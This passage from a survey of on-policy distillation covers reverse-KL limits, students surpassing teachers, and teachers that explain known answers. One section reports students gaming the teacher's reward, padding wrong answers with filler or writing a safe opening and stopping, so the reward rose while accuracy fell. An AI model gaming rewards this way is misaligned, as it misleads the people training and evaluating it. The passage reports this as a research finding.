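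Tang and Yang explain the failure on facts as in the example of "8" and "0": a student that doesn't know a fact gives the right token a negligible probability, and reverse KL does almost nothing to raise it. This explanation is probably incomplete, because they also report that the student spread its probability over several digits it could not tell apart. If the right digit has a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.001, reverse KL pushes it up about as strongly as forward KL does. The experiment clearly shows that the choice of loss matters, but it doesn't establish why.

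### Tests on real questions

The same contrast appeared in a test with real questions, again using reverse KL. One teacher was trained on 809 questions and answers about events in 2026, which were too recent to be in the student's training data. Another was trained on worked solutions to competition mathematics problems.

| Model | Questions about 2026 | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 11.3% | 17.4% |
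| Teacher that studied the 2026 questions | 84.6% | 13.9% |
| Its student | 9.6% | 19.4% |
| Teacher that studied mathematics | 12.2% | 43.8% |
| Its student | 10.8% | 23.9% |

The student learned none of the new facts, even though it practised on the test questions themselves. Similarly, in Yue and Vance's experiments, judges' scores changed students' habits but added almost no knowledge. In Thinking Machines Lab's work, the student learned company documents by supervised fine-tuning, before any distillation.

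The evidence on mathematics is weaker. The student went from 35 to 48 correct answers out of 201, closing about a quarter of the gap to its teacher's 88. The student trained by the other teacher gained four, although that teacher was worse at mathematics than the student. Some of the first student's 13 extra correct answers may therefore be due to chance or extra practice. Tang and Yang report no test of forward KL on these questions.

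### Two ceilings

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) examines how much distillation can improve small students. The experiments used Qwen3-8B to teach students with 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters, both with and without thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers. The thinking-mode students had first trained on short worked solutions. Students made 48 attempts at each AIME 2026 and AMC problem and 32 at each of 200 GSM8K problems. An attempt counted as correct if any answer the student presented as final was correct. The table shows averages over the three tests, and pass@n means success in at least one of all the attempts at a problem.

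| Student | Pass@1 before | Pass@n before | Pass@1 after | Pass@n after | Teacher's pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, no thinking | 42.7% | 73.6% | 54.9% | 79.1% | 59.5% |
| 1.7B, no thinking | 29.4% | 64.6% | 44.0% | 72.5% | 59.5% |
| 0.6B, no thinking | 4.8% | 51.2% | 32.8% | 59.3% | 59.5% |
| 4B, thinking | 53.2% | 76.8% | 65.1% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| 1.7B, thinking | 35.8% | 66.4% | 39.2% | 62.8% | 85.7% |
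| 0.6B, thinking | 23.8% | 59.1% | 29.4% | 52.1% | 85.7% |

The first ceiling on the distilled student's pass@1 is the student's pass@n before distillation. The distilled student stayed below it in all 27 combinations of test, student size and training route. The second is the teacher's pass@1, and smaller students finished further below it. Some students in other studies outperform their teachers, but none did so here on average.

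The first ceiling is loose, because a student could learn to solve many new problems and still have a pass@1 below its old pass@48. Better evidence is that at most an eighth of the improvement came from problems the student had never solved before distillation. For most students, one attempt after training was as likely to succeed as the best of two to four attempts before it. The equivalent was 8 to 15 attempts only for students that had rarely given a clear answer at the start.

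The one large exception was AIME 2026, where the 4-billion-parameter student in thinking mode went from solving 12 of the 30 problems at least once to solving 21. Together with Tang and Yang's result on trees, this suggests that a student's earlier pass@k usually predicts its later results but doesn't strictly limit them. In both cases, the student was not much smaller than its teacher.

Failure to stop held back the two smaller thinking-mode students. The share of the smallest student's attempts with no final answer rose from 33% before distillation to 58% after. Many of these attempts contained the right number early on, but the student kept writing until it reached the token limit. At most of the places where a student ended its reasoning, the teacher also favoured stopping. But in a typical answer that ran on, the teacher never gave stopping a probability above about one in ten million.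 The teacher normally stops after a finished derivation, and the small students seldom produced one. Correcting every token therefore helps little if the student never reaches a point where the teacher would do the right thing.

### The Qwen3 results

The best-known evidence that distillation can extend what a student can do comes from Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. They started with an 8-billion-parameter student already trained on teachers' written answers, then trained it further with either reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation.

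| Further training | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@64 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@64 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 90.0% | 42.8% | 83.3% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 55.5% | 83.3% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 65.5% | 86.7% | 1,800 |

Distillation took less compute than reinforcement learning and made the student more accurate on a single attempt. It also raised pass@64, which reinforcement learning did not. The Qwen developers conclude that distillation expanded what the student could explore. But each test has 30 problems, so the gain in pass@64 is only one problem per test, and it might disappear with more attempts. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a 1.7-billion-parameter student up to 1,024 attempts and found that the model without distillation gradually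 caught up with the distilled ones.

The saving in compute has more support. Thinking Machines Lab raised a similar student from 60% to 70% on AIME 2024 in about 150 training steps, and estimated that more supervised fine-tuning would have needed 9 to 30 times as much compute. In a second experiment, the lab trained a model by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy caught up in fewer than ten steps. Most of the compute for reinforcement learning had gone into finding a good strategy. Copying that strategy took little compute, but as Song and Zheng's objection implies, someone still has to find it first.

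### Teachers that fail the training problems

A teacher may not need to answer the training problems correctly if the student is copying its strategy. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, using two students and two teachers for each. They collected 7,000 mathematics problems that both teachers had answered correctly and 7,000 that both had answered wrongly, and trained each student on one set or the other. The table shows the change in the student's average accuracy on six competition tests, in percentage points.

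| Student | Teacher | Trained on problems the teachers failed | Trained on problems the teachers solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | +6.1 | +4.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math | +13.7 | +13.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | +1.2 | +0.2 |

Students learned at least as much from problems their teachers had failed as from problems their teachers had solved. The choice of teacher mattered far more. The two successful teachers had received extra reinforcement learning in mathematics, and one of them, JustRL-1.5B, was the same model as the first student with that training added. The two unsuccessful teachers were larger models built by the same recipe as their students.

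The experiment shows that the students learned from something other than the teachers' final answers. It doesn't show that the teachers could teach with problems wholly beyond them, because "failed" means only that the teacher got the problem wrong in a single attempt, and the teachers would have solved some of those problems on another try.

Yang and colleagues suggest that students partly learn where to be nearly certain of the next token and where to spread probability across several. To test whether this pattern matters by itself, they made an artificial teacher from a copy of the student, R1-Distill-1.5B. They adjusted the copy's certainty at each token to match that of JustRL-1.5B, without changing the order in which it ranked the possible tokens. An unaltered copy would have taught the student nothing, because the two would have given identical probabilities. The altered copy raised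 the student's accuracy by 2.2 points in 100 steps, compared with 4.8 points for JustRL-1.5B itself, so nearly half of the benefit could come from the pattern of certainty alone.

The reverse experiment kept a successful teacher's rankings but replaced its pattern of certainty with an unsuccessful teacher's. Most of the gain remained, so the rankings matter too.

### When a more capable teacher teaches worse

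R1-Distill-7B had much more capacity than its student, but its student learned nothing from it. Wang and colleagues found a clearer reversal when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Both teachers in the table had improved through reinforcement learning. The figures are averages over seven mathematics tests.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Student after plain distillation | Student with extreme rewards limited |
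|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-GRPO | 50.2 | 28.1 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-GRPO | 65.4 | 26.7 | 28.1 |

The stronger teacher led the weaker one by 15 points but produced a slightly worse student. Wang and colleagues also describe a run in which the stronger teacher's student stayed near 2% on AIME 2025. That run probably overstates the problem, because their summary results show students of the same teacher scoring 9% to 14% on the same test.

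To explain the reversal, they measured whether the teacher's rewards favoured the student's correct attempts:

informativeness = average token reward in correct attempts − average token reward in wrong attempts

The stronger teacher's rewards remained lower on average for correct attempts than for wrong ones, perhaps because the student's correct solutions looked unlike the teacher's own. The weaker teacher's rewards showed the same pattern at first, but it reversed as the student changed. When the student was the ordinary Qwen3-1.7B, which had already had extensive further training, the stronger teacher produced better results on two of four competition tests, about equal results on a third and worse results on the last. A teacher's quality therefore depends on the student, which agrees with the condition in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* that the two models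 must reason in compatible ways.

Wang and colleagues also found that students could exploit the rewards, although Thinking Machines Lab had called reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the teacher assigns a high probability to the student's text. Many training programs average the rewards over the length of the answer, so some students diluted the penalty for wrong answers by padding them with filler. Others wrote a safe opening sentence and stopped. In both cases the average reward rose while accuracy fell. Limiting extreme rewards prevented much of this.

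In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), students improved quickly under distillation and then levelled off, and accuracy could fall when teacher and student came from different model families. The team's remedy uses the teacher's preferences only in attempts that reached the correct answer, and ordinary reinforcement learning for the rest. This raised a 4-billion-parameter student from 46.3 to 59.0 on a set of mathematics tests, 3 points more than distillation alone, but it requires ground-truth answers.

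It is not settled which attempts the teacher should correct. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, by researchers at Apple, reports that a teacher's corrections come closest to the ideal update on the student's wrong attempts and become noisy on correct ones. This seems to favour correcting wrong attempts, contrary to the earlier result. The two results may be compatible, since a correction can point in a useful direction on average and still be unreliable when the teacher and student differ greatly.

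Before training, Yang and colleagues compared where student and teacher were uncertain along the student's text, to predict how much the student would gain. Over ten pairs, the teachers whose patterns of uncertainty differed most from the student's produced the largest gains. But all ten pairs were closely related models, so the comparison may never have included a teacher that was too different.

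### What the student receives

The explanation that best fits these results is that a student trained with reverse KL learns how the teacher would continue from the points the student itself reaches, including which earlier result to use, which steps to consider and where to keep several options open. These habits carry over to new problems, as with the trees of new shapes, and a teacher can show them even in a solution that ends with the wrong answer. A fact about one event does not carry over to new problems, and a student that never finishes a derivation cannot learn from the teacher to stop after one.

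A teacher could therefore help with a problem it cannot solve, as long as its next steps are better than the student's. The student might then combine those steps with facts that only it has learned. But the loss does not reward a correct answer over the teacher's answer, so any advantage over the teacher would be a by-product of the training.

Ground truth also reaches the students indirectly, through their teachers. JustRL-1.5B, Qwen3-4B-RL-Math and Qwen3-1.7B-GRPO had all acquired their useful behaviour through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with known answers, so their students did not need the answers themselves.

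## Cases in which the small model beat its teacher

A student trained to match its teacher can outperform it partway through training. In *Beyond the Teacher*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) used on-policy distillation to train small models as agents. In one environment, ALFWorld, the agent reads a description of a room and types commands to complete household tasks, such as heating an apple and putting it on a side table. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and ScienceWorld consists of simple science experiments. The students were Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma-4-E4B, and their teachers were models from the same families with 27 and 31 billion parameters.

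The table shows the share of test tasks completed. The last column belongs to a remedy described below.

| Student | Environment | Before training | Best checkpoint | End of training | Teacher | End, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | ALFWorld | 16.5% | 82.8% | 73.7% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Gemma | WebShop | 27.3% | 44.3% | 40.5% | 38.0% | 48.1% |
| Gemma | ScienceWorld | 22.6% | 53.9% | 53.9% | 61.1% | 61.7% |
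| Qwen | ALFWorld | 11.6% | 86.1% | 80.7% | 80.0% | 91.0% |
| Qwen | WebShop | 7.9% | 44.0% | 38.0% | 34.1% | 50.3% |
| Qwen | ScienceWorld | 6.1% | 44.4% | 41.3% | 42.4% | 55.9% |

On household tasks, the Gemma student scored well above its teacher, then lost much of its lead as training continued. Zhong and colleagues call this distillation overshoot. It happened in five of the six pairings, and in four of them the student was still ahead at the end. The team used the test results to select the best checkpoints, but the end-of-training figures involve no selection.

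These ordinary runs used no ground truth. The teacher corrected every attempt in the same way, whether or not the student had completed the task. The runs are therefore the clearest evidence so far that a teacher's feedback alone can train a student to outperform the teacher.

However, the teachers had no practice in these environments. The Gemma teacher completed every household task that only required moving an object, but 36% of those that involved cleaning one. A better prompt or a few examples might have closed some of that gap.

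### Repair and erosion

Zhong and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to two effects of copying. Training corrects the student's bad decisions, but it also weakens the student's tendency to make good ones that the teacher would not have made.

One task was to heat an apple and put it on a side table. Before training, the Qwen student gave the command "go to microwave" a probability of about 0.0001, and after 15 updates it gave 0.87. Its probability for "heat apple" fell from 0.82 to 0.58 over the same updates because the teacher gave that command only 0.076. The chance of choosing both commands rose from almost nothing to about 50%. If the student had continued until it matched the teacher's 0.076, that chance would have dropped to about 7% and the student would have lost the route it had found, though the teacher might still complete the task by another route.

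A simple model in the paper shows how repair and erosion can produce an overshoot. An attempt succeeds only if the agent makes two decisions correctly. The teacher gets each one right 83% of the time, so it succeeds in 0.83 × 0.83 = 68.9% of attempts, like the Gemma teacher. The student starts with one strength, which it gets right 99% of the time, and one weakness, which it gets right 10% of the time. With p as the student's probability of a correct decision and q as the teacher's, training changes p at this speed:

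speed of change = rate × p × (1 − p) × (q − p)

The rate is 1 for the weakness and 0.025 for the strength. Solving the equation gives the following values, with time in arbitrary units:

| Time | Strength | Weakness | Student's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 49% |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 69% |
| 40 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 82% |
| 460 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 79% |
| 770 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 75% |
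| Limit | 0.83 | 0.83 | 69% |

The student moves closer to the teacher throughout training, so the training loss does not show when success starts to fall. If the student starts no better than the teacher at either decision, it never overtakes the teacher.

Zhong and colleagues chose the model's rates for illustration, and erosion in actual training was much faster. Near the Qwen student's peak, the average probability of successful actions that the teacher strongly disfavoured fell from 0.36 to 0.12 within five updates. The model may also misrepresent where the student's strengths come from. In the Gemma runs with the remedy, the successful actions that the teacher disfavoured had a median probability of only 0.002 before training, so the student learned most of them during training, perhaps by generalising from the teacher's corrections to other decisions. The model excludes such generalisation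 because it treats the two decisions as independent.

The results for individual tasks fit the explanation better. At its peak, each student completed 57% of the household tasks that its teacher usually failed, while the teachers completed 16% (Qwen) and 5% (Gemma). The students also completed 93% to 95% of the tasks that their teachers usually completed. Most of the later losses were on tasks the teacher usually failed. On tasks the teacher never completed in the evaluation, the student's success rate fell after the peak by 27 points (Qwen) and 22 points (Gemma), so the students must have completed at least 27% and 22% of those tasks at their peak.

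Stopping early would keep only some of the gains because success peaks at different times for different kinds of task. The Gemma student's success at examining objects under a lamp peaked at 74% after 15 updates and ended at 28%, while its success at heating and cooling peaked after 30 updates and held. Replacing forward KL with reverse KL did not prevent the fall either.

### A remedy that needs to know the outcome

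Zhong and colleagues' remedy is Success-Preserving On-Policy Distillation (SPOD). It protects an action if the attempt succeeded and the student gave the action a higher probability than the teacher did. For protected actions, training drops the teacher's correction and raises the student's probability if it is below 0.5. The teacher corrects all other actions as usual.

Dropping the corrections produced most of the gain. That change alone raised the final success rate on household tasks from 80.7% to 87.8% for Qwen and from 73.7% to 87.0% for Gemma. The push towards 0.5 alone gave lower rates, 84.5% and 72.6%, because the teacher's corrections still opposed it. In a one-decision version of the paper's model, the two effects balance where p² = q, with p the small model's probability of an action and q the teacher's, so an action to which the teacher gives 0.16 settles at 0.4. Combining both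 changes gave 91.0% for Qwen and 88.9% for Gemma.

Leaving successful attempts entirely uncorrected worked almost as well as protecting single actions, with 87.5% and 86.3%. This agrees with the Apple researchers' finding that a teacher's corrections are most useful on wrong attempts.

With SPOD, the students beat their teachers in all six pairings, by 0.6 to 20 points. But SPOD requires ground truth on whether each attempt succeeded. The team also trained the Qwen student by GRPO using only this ground truth, without a teacher. The ground truth was enough for the student to beat the teacher in all three environments, with scores of 85.2%, 42.8% and 52.8%. The teacher's corrections added about 5 points on average and cut the training compute to roughly a quarter.

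### Going further in the teacher's direction

A student can also aim past its teacher on purpose. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, started with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and trained a copy of it by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with known answers. The copy then taught the original. Ordinary distillation would move the student's probabilities to where reinforcement learning had moved the teacher's. Reward extrapolation moves them further in the same direction:

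log student = log teacher + (λ − 1) × (log teacher − log starting model)

The probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. With λ = 1, this is ordinary distillation. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and reinforcement learning raised the probability of the first from 0.2 to 0.5. With λ = 1.25, the student's target for that token is 0.59.

| Average score | Starting model | Teacher | Ordinary distillation | Extrapolation, λ = 1.25 |
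|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 15.4 | 46.0 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| Mathematics, teacher trained for longer | 15.4 | 51.9 | 51.7 | 52.2 |
| Programming | 52.4 | 61.2 | 60.8 | 62.1 |
| Programming, teacher trained for longer | 52.4 | 63.1 | 62.9 | 64.3 |

The students beat their teachers by only 0.3 to 2 points. Yang and colleagues chose λ after seeing results on the same tests. The extrapolated students also wrote longer answers, which used more compute per problem. Extrapolation exaggerates every change in the teacher, including accidental ones, and setting λ to 1.5 could make training unstable and lower the scores.

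The method probably produces some of the gains that further reinforcement learning would have produced. Training the mathematics teacher for 100 more steps raised its score by 0.9 points, less than the student's 2-point lead after 50 steps of distillation. But a teacher trained for 1,200 steps in total, instead of 500, reached 51.9, well above the first student. The student also received ground-truth information through its teacher, as in the earlier distillation experiments.

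Extrapolation did not enable the student to beat a much larger teacher. The 30-billion-parameter teacher scored 59.7 in mathematics, while the same 4-billion-parameter student scored 45.3 with extrapolation and 42.6 with ordinary distillation.

### Learning from a teacher's better attempts

A student can beat its teacher's average attempt by learning only from the teacher's better attempts. In *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a teacher answer each training question many times. If at least 70% of its more careful answers agreed, the researchers treated the shared answer as correct. They first trained the student to copy the teacher's solutions that reached this answer. They then used the agreed answers to label the student's own attempts, trained a scoring model on those labels, and improved the student by reinforcement learning.

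A 3-billion-parameter student taught by Llama3-8B scored 83.0% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, while its teacher scored 81.0%. The difference was 27 problems out of 1,319. The student had reached only 79.8% by copying solutions, and overtook the teacher after reinforcement learning. It led by 0.1 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of professional knowledge, and scored 4 points below the teacher on harder variations of the GSM8K problems. No student came close to the 70-billion-parameter teacher, which scored 93.2% on GSM8K.

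Training used no reference answers, although the team chose the checkpoint by its accuracy on separate validation questions. The comparison also favours the student because it learned from the teacher's majority vote, while the teacher's score comes from a single answer per question. The teacher might have outscored the student if its test answers had also been chosen by majority vote.

*CODA* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to operate four scientific programs through screenshots and mouse clicks. A 32-billion-parameter planner decides what to do next, and a smaller, fixed model turns each plan into a click or a command. The team used reinforcement learning to train a specialist planner for each program. They then trained a single generalist, starting again from the original planner, to copy 770 of the specialists' attempts that a judge had approved.

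| Success rate, averaged over the four programs | One attempt | At least one of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained planner alone | 7.6% | 19.5% |
| Specialist teachers | 14.4% | 32.1% |
| Generalist student | 21.0% | 40.0% |

The selection of training examples probably explains most of the student's lead. The judge approved an attempt only if several votes by 72-billion-parameter models all agreed that it had succeeded. In a separate test on the same programs, 70% of the attempts it approved were real successes, compared with 42% of those approved by a single vote. If it did as well on the specialists' attempts, about 70% of the examples the student learned from were successful, while the specialists themselves succeeded 14% of the time. The student's single attempts were still less successful than the best of eight by its teachers.

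The generalist also outscored the untuned 72-billion-parameter model that Sun and colleagues used to build the judge. They report 12.9% for that model, although its four separate scores average 16.3%. This is the closest case to a student beating its judge, but the comparison was unequal because the 72-billion-parameter model worked without the second model that carries out the clicks. The judge had also learned from judgments by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro that the team had checked against real outcomes, so ground truth influenced its verdicts.

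### Small research agents

A specialised agent trained with a large model's help can also compete with the best general models. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and scientific papers and write long reports with citations. The student first learned to imitate 16,000 examples written by GPT-5. It then learned from scores given by GPT-4.1-mini, using criteria written by GPT-4.1. Throughout training, GPT-4.1 compared the student's latest reports and added criteria that distinguished good ones from bad ones, including some against tricks such as copying sources word for word.

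| System | Average over four tests |
|---|---|
| Untrained student, same search tools | 31.9 |
| After copying GPT-5's examples | 53.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 65.6 |
| GPT-5, same search tools | 51.3 |
| GPT-5, different search set-up | 65.8 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 64.9 |

The student scored 14 points higher than GPT-5, the model whose examples it had copied, when both used the same tools. But GPT-5's score rose by almost exactly as much when it used a different search set-up, so it had probably made poor use of the student's tools. Language models marked the tests, using criteria that people had written or checked. For 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, medical experts had listed the facts that a good answer should contain. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro with search found more of those facts than the student did.

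Training also worked without a strong model to score the student's reports. When Shao and colleagues used the untrained student as both judge and author of the criteria, 1,000 training steps added 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 points with the GPT-4.1 models. In a separate comparison, random rewards did worse than both versions of the criteria the team tested. The judge seems to have an advantage because it sees search results and several reports to compare, which the student lacks when it writes. This is the best evidence so far for Li and colleagues' expectation that weaker models can be useful coaches, although the student had already learned a great deal from GPT-5.

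### A small model that can call a large one

*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a report mainly by NVIDIA researchers, describes an 8-billion-parameter model that decides which tools to use for each step of a problem. Its tools include search, a code interpreter and other language models such as GPT-5. Training rewarded correct answers and low cost. GPT-5 served as a grader rather than a teacher, comparing the small model's answers with the known ones.

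The table shows results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Cost and time are per-question averages across this test and a second one.

| Model in charge | Tools | Score | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Search and code | 35.1% | 30 cents | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Search, code and other models | 21.2% | 18 cents | 14 minutes |
| Untrained student | Search and code | 4.7% | 1 cent | 2 minutes |
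| Untrained student | Search, code and other models | 30.6% | 28 cents | 18 minutes |
| Trained student | Search, code and other models | 37.1% | 9 cents | 8 minutes |

Most of the student's score came from access to larger models, which raised it from 4.7% to 30.6% before any training. Training added another 6.5 points. The trained student had learned when to call GPT-5 and when a cheaper tool would do, though it had no more knowledge than GPT-5. GPT-5 was much worse at making this choice because it passed most of the work to its smaller version, GPT-5-mini. The clearest benefit of training was therefore that the student cost about a third as much to use as GPT-5 with search and code.

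A team of small models can also beat a large one without its help. In *SAT* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026), three 4-billion-parameter agents trained by reinforcement learning beat Qwen3-32B, which served only as a comparison, by 3.9% on average on AIME 2024 and 2025. So when a coached team beats a large model, the coach may not be the reason.

### Training and running costs

Specialised agents are cheap to run but can be expensive to train. DR Tulu costs about $0.0018 per question, while OpenAI Deep Research costs about $1.80. Training DR Tulu to imitate GPT-5's examples took 136 GPU hours, but the final run of reinforcement learning took 27,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, that final run would cost $54,000, which the saving over OpenAI Deep Research would cover after about 30,000 questions. This estimate excludes the cost of GPT-5's examples, the judge's scores and earlier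 trial runs.

DR Tulu's training cost takes much longer to recover when the alternative is a cheaper model. Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model with 30 billion parameters, costs about $0.03 per question, so DR Tulu would need to answer almost two million questions to break even. DR Tulu also scores 15.6 points higher than Tongyi DeepResearch, which may be a better reason to train it than the saving.

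### What the wins have in common

The next table compares the cases by the four ways a small model can beat its teacher: higher accuracy on equal terms, higher accuracy with extra tools or agents, equal accuracy at lower cost, and higher accuracy on one narrow task. It uses the household-task results from Zhong and colleagues and the mathematics results from Yang and colleagues.

| Case | Student | Teacher's direct performance | Equal tools and budget? | Ground truth in training | Checkpoint | Kind of win |
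|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, ordinary distillation, Gemma | 73.7% | 68.9% | Same environment | None | End of training | Equal terms, narrow task |
| Zhong and colleagues, SPOD, Gemma | 88.9% | 68.9% | Same environment | Success of each attempt | End of training | Equal terms, narrow task |
| Yang and colleagues, extrapolation | 48.0 | 46.0 | Same limit, but longer answers | Through the teacher | Fixed length, λ chosen on the tests | Nearly equal terms |
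| Zhang and colleagues, GSM8K | 83.0% | 81.0% | One answer each | None | Best on validation questions | Equal terms, narrow task |
| Sun and colleagues | 21.0% | 14.4% (specialists) | Yes | Through the judge | Unclear | Equal terms |
| Shao and colleagues | 65.6 | 51.3 or 65.8 (GPT-5) | Same tools for the first figure only | Some of the copied examples | Unclear | Narrow task, lower cost |
| Su and colleagues | 37.1% | 35.1% (GPT-5, not a teacher) | No, the student can call GPT-5 | Known answers | Unclear | Extra tools, lower cost |
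| MAPPA, AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 72.0% | No, three agents with code but a shorter limit | Known answers | Best on the test | None shown |

In most of these cases, the student learned from something better than the teacher's typical attempt. Zhang and colleagues used the teacher's majority vote, and Sun and colleagues used attempts that a judge had approved. Extrapolation continued an improvement that reinforcement learning had begun. In DR Tulu, the judge could compare several reports and look up the facts. The exception is the ordinary runs of Zhong and colleagues, where the student copied everything and stayed ahead of the teacher only because it had not finished copying.

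The wins on equal terms also came against teachers that were about the same size as the student, less than three times larger, or new to the environment. The student stayed well behind when the teacher was much larger and already good at the task, as with the 30-billion-parameter mathematics teacher and the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Agent tasks in an unfamiliar environment are therefore a more promising place than competition mathematics to look for a student that beats its coach. In MAPPA, the more promising candidate is the data-science team.

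The largest leads required ground truth. SPOD students trained with it finished up to 20 points ahead of their teachers, while no student trained without it finished more than 5 points ahead. But GRPO with ground truth and no teacher also beat the Qwen teacher in every environment. In this setting, the teacher mainly helped students learn faster and reach somewhat higher scores.

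## Teachers that help with problems they cannot solve

Some researchers have designed teachers that depend much less on their own skill at the task than those described so far. Such a teacher might explain a known answer, write practice problems, read the marking criteria or correct a better model's occasional mistakes.

### Explaining a known answer

A teacher that cannot solve a problem may still be able to explain the solution. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, gave a 7-billion-parameter teacher both the question and the correct solution, and trained it to write the reasoning that connects them. The reward comes from a second 7-billion-parameter model, which plays the student:

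reward = average log(student's probability of each solution token) − 3 × average KL(teacher ‖ student)

The first term measures the probability the student assigns to the correct solution, given the question and the explanation. The second compares the teacher's and student's next-token probabilities at each token of the explanation, where the teacher has the solution and the student has only the question and the explanation so far. Two smaller terms penalise the worst single tokens.

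Without the second term, the teacher could earn a high reward by giving the answer away. Suppose one explanation states the answer at once and another works towards it step by step. The first makes the solution very probable, with an average log probability of −0.1, but the student would give the answer a low probability at that point, so the KL is 0.5. The second has an average log probability of −0.4 and a KL of 0.2. The rewards are −1.6 and −1.0, so the teacher learns to explain step by step. When the two terms were poorly balanced, teachers repeated themselves or wrote overly long explanations. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) describes a similar problem with mathematics tutors that earn rewards for what a student model can later do alone. Whether this reward favours teaching over giving the answer away depends on how the researchers measure learning.

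The trained teacher wrote explanations for about 17,000 mathematics and programming problems, and new students were trained on them by supervised fine-tuning. Other students were trained on edited versions of DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the same problems. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters.

| Student | Studied | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Nothing | 10.0% | 74.2% | 33.3% | 39.2% |
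| 7 billion | DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 20.0% | 82.0% | 37.8% | 46.6% |
| 7 billion | The 7-billion teacher's explanations | 23.3% | 82.8% | 42.4% | 49.5% |
| 32 billion | Nothing | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% | 53.2% |
| 32 billion | DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 63.3% | 93.0% | 58.1% | 71.5% |
| 32 billion | The 7-billion teacher's explanations | 66.7% | 93.4% | 59.6% | 73.2% |

The larger student gained 20 points from a teacher less than a quarter of its size. Before training, the student scored 14 points higher than the model the teacher was built from. Sakana AI, where the three researchers work, announced figures of 26.3% and 37.6% for the two students, which appear to be increases relative to the untrained students' averages, not test scores.

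The small teacher's lead over DeepSeek-R1 is less certain. On AIME, it is one problem out of 30 for each student, and on a programming test the smaller student did slightly worse with the small teacher. The lead was clearer when the 32-billion-parameter student was trained on only 1,000 examples. It averaged 71.4% with the small teacher and 65.6% with DeepSeek-R1.

Before its reinforcement learning, the small teacher learned the new format from examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and the model used as its student had also learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can teach reasoning at least as well as a very large one, but it does not show that a small model can learn to do this without training data from a very large one.

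For comparison, Cetin and colleagues trained another 7-billion-parameter teacher in the usual way, by rewarding correct answers, and had it write solutions from the questions alone. Students that studied these solutions and then went through reinforcement learning themselves averaged 38.6%, slightly below the untrained model. Students that started from the explanations of the teacher that was given the answers averaged 50.5%. But the two teachers also differed in their rewards and, it seems, in their practice on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of giving the teacher the answer.

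In another test, the teacher wrote 16 explanations of each solution before its reinforcement learning. The researchers ranked these by the reward formula and trained one student on each rank. Higher ranks produced better students, with a correlation of 0.89. The top-ranked explanations gave 90% as much improvement as DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the teacher could already explain well when given the answer, provided that the formula picked out its best attempts.

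### Practice problems for tasks the teacher fails

A teacher can also help with a problem that it never sees. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, used two copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as teacher and student. They collected competition problems that the model had failed in all of 128 attempts, which left ordinary reinforcement learning almost no successes to reinforce. Their method, SOAR, repeats four steps:

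1. The teacher writes four sets of 64 practice problems, each with an answer.
2. Four copies of the student train briefly on each set.
3. The copies attempt 64 of the hard problems. The reward for the set is their average gain in accuracy over the student before this practice.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the teacher more likely to write problems like those in the best sets.

When the average gain over three rounds exceeds one percentage point, a trained copy becomes the new starting student. The teacher then has to find problems that help a better student.

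Sundaram and colleagues trained fresh students on the 128 to 256 practice problems that had led to such promotions and on half of the hard problems, then tested them on the other half. The table compares these students with students trained in other ways. The researchers did not use OlympiadBench to train the teachers, and SOAR's practice problems for it came from the HARP runs.

| Student's training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@32 | HARP, pass@32 | OlympiadBench, pass@32 |
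|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 7.5% | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| Hard problems only | 0.5% | 9.6% | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| Hard problems only, four times as many attempts | 1.4% | 12.4% | – | – |
| Hard problems and problems from a teacher rewarded for difficulty | 1.0% | 14.1% | 9.6% | 9.1% |
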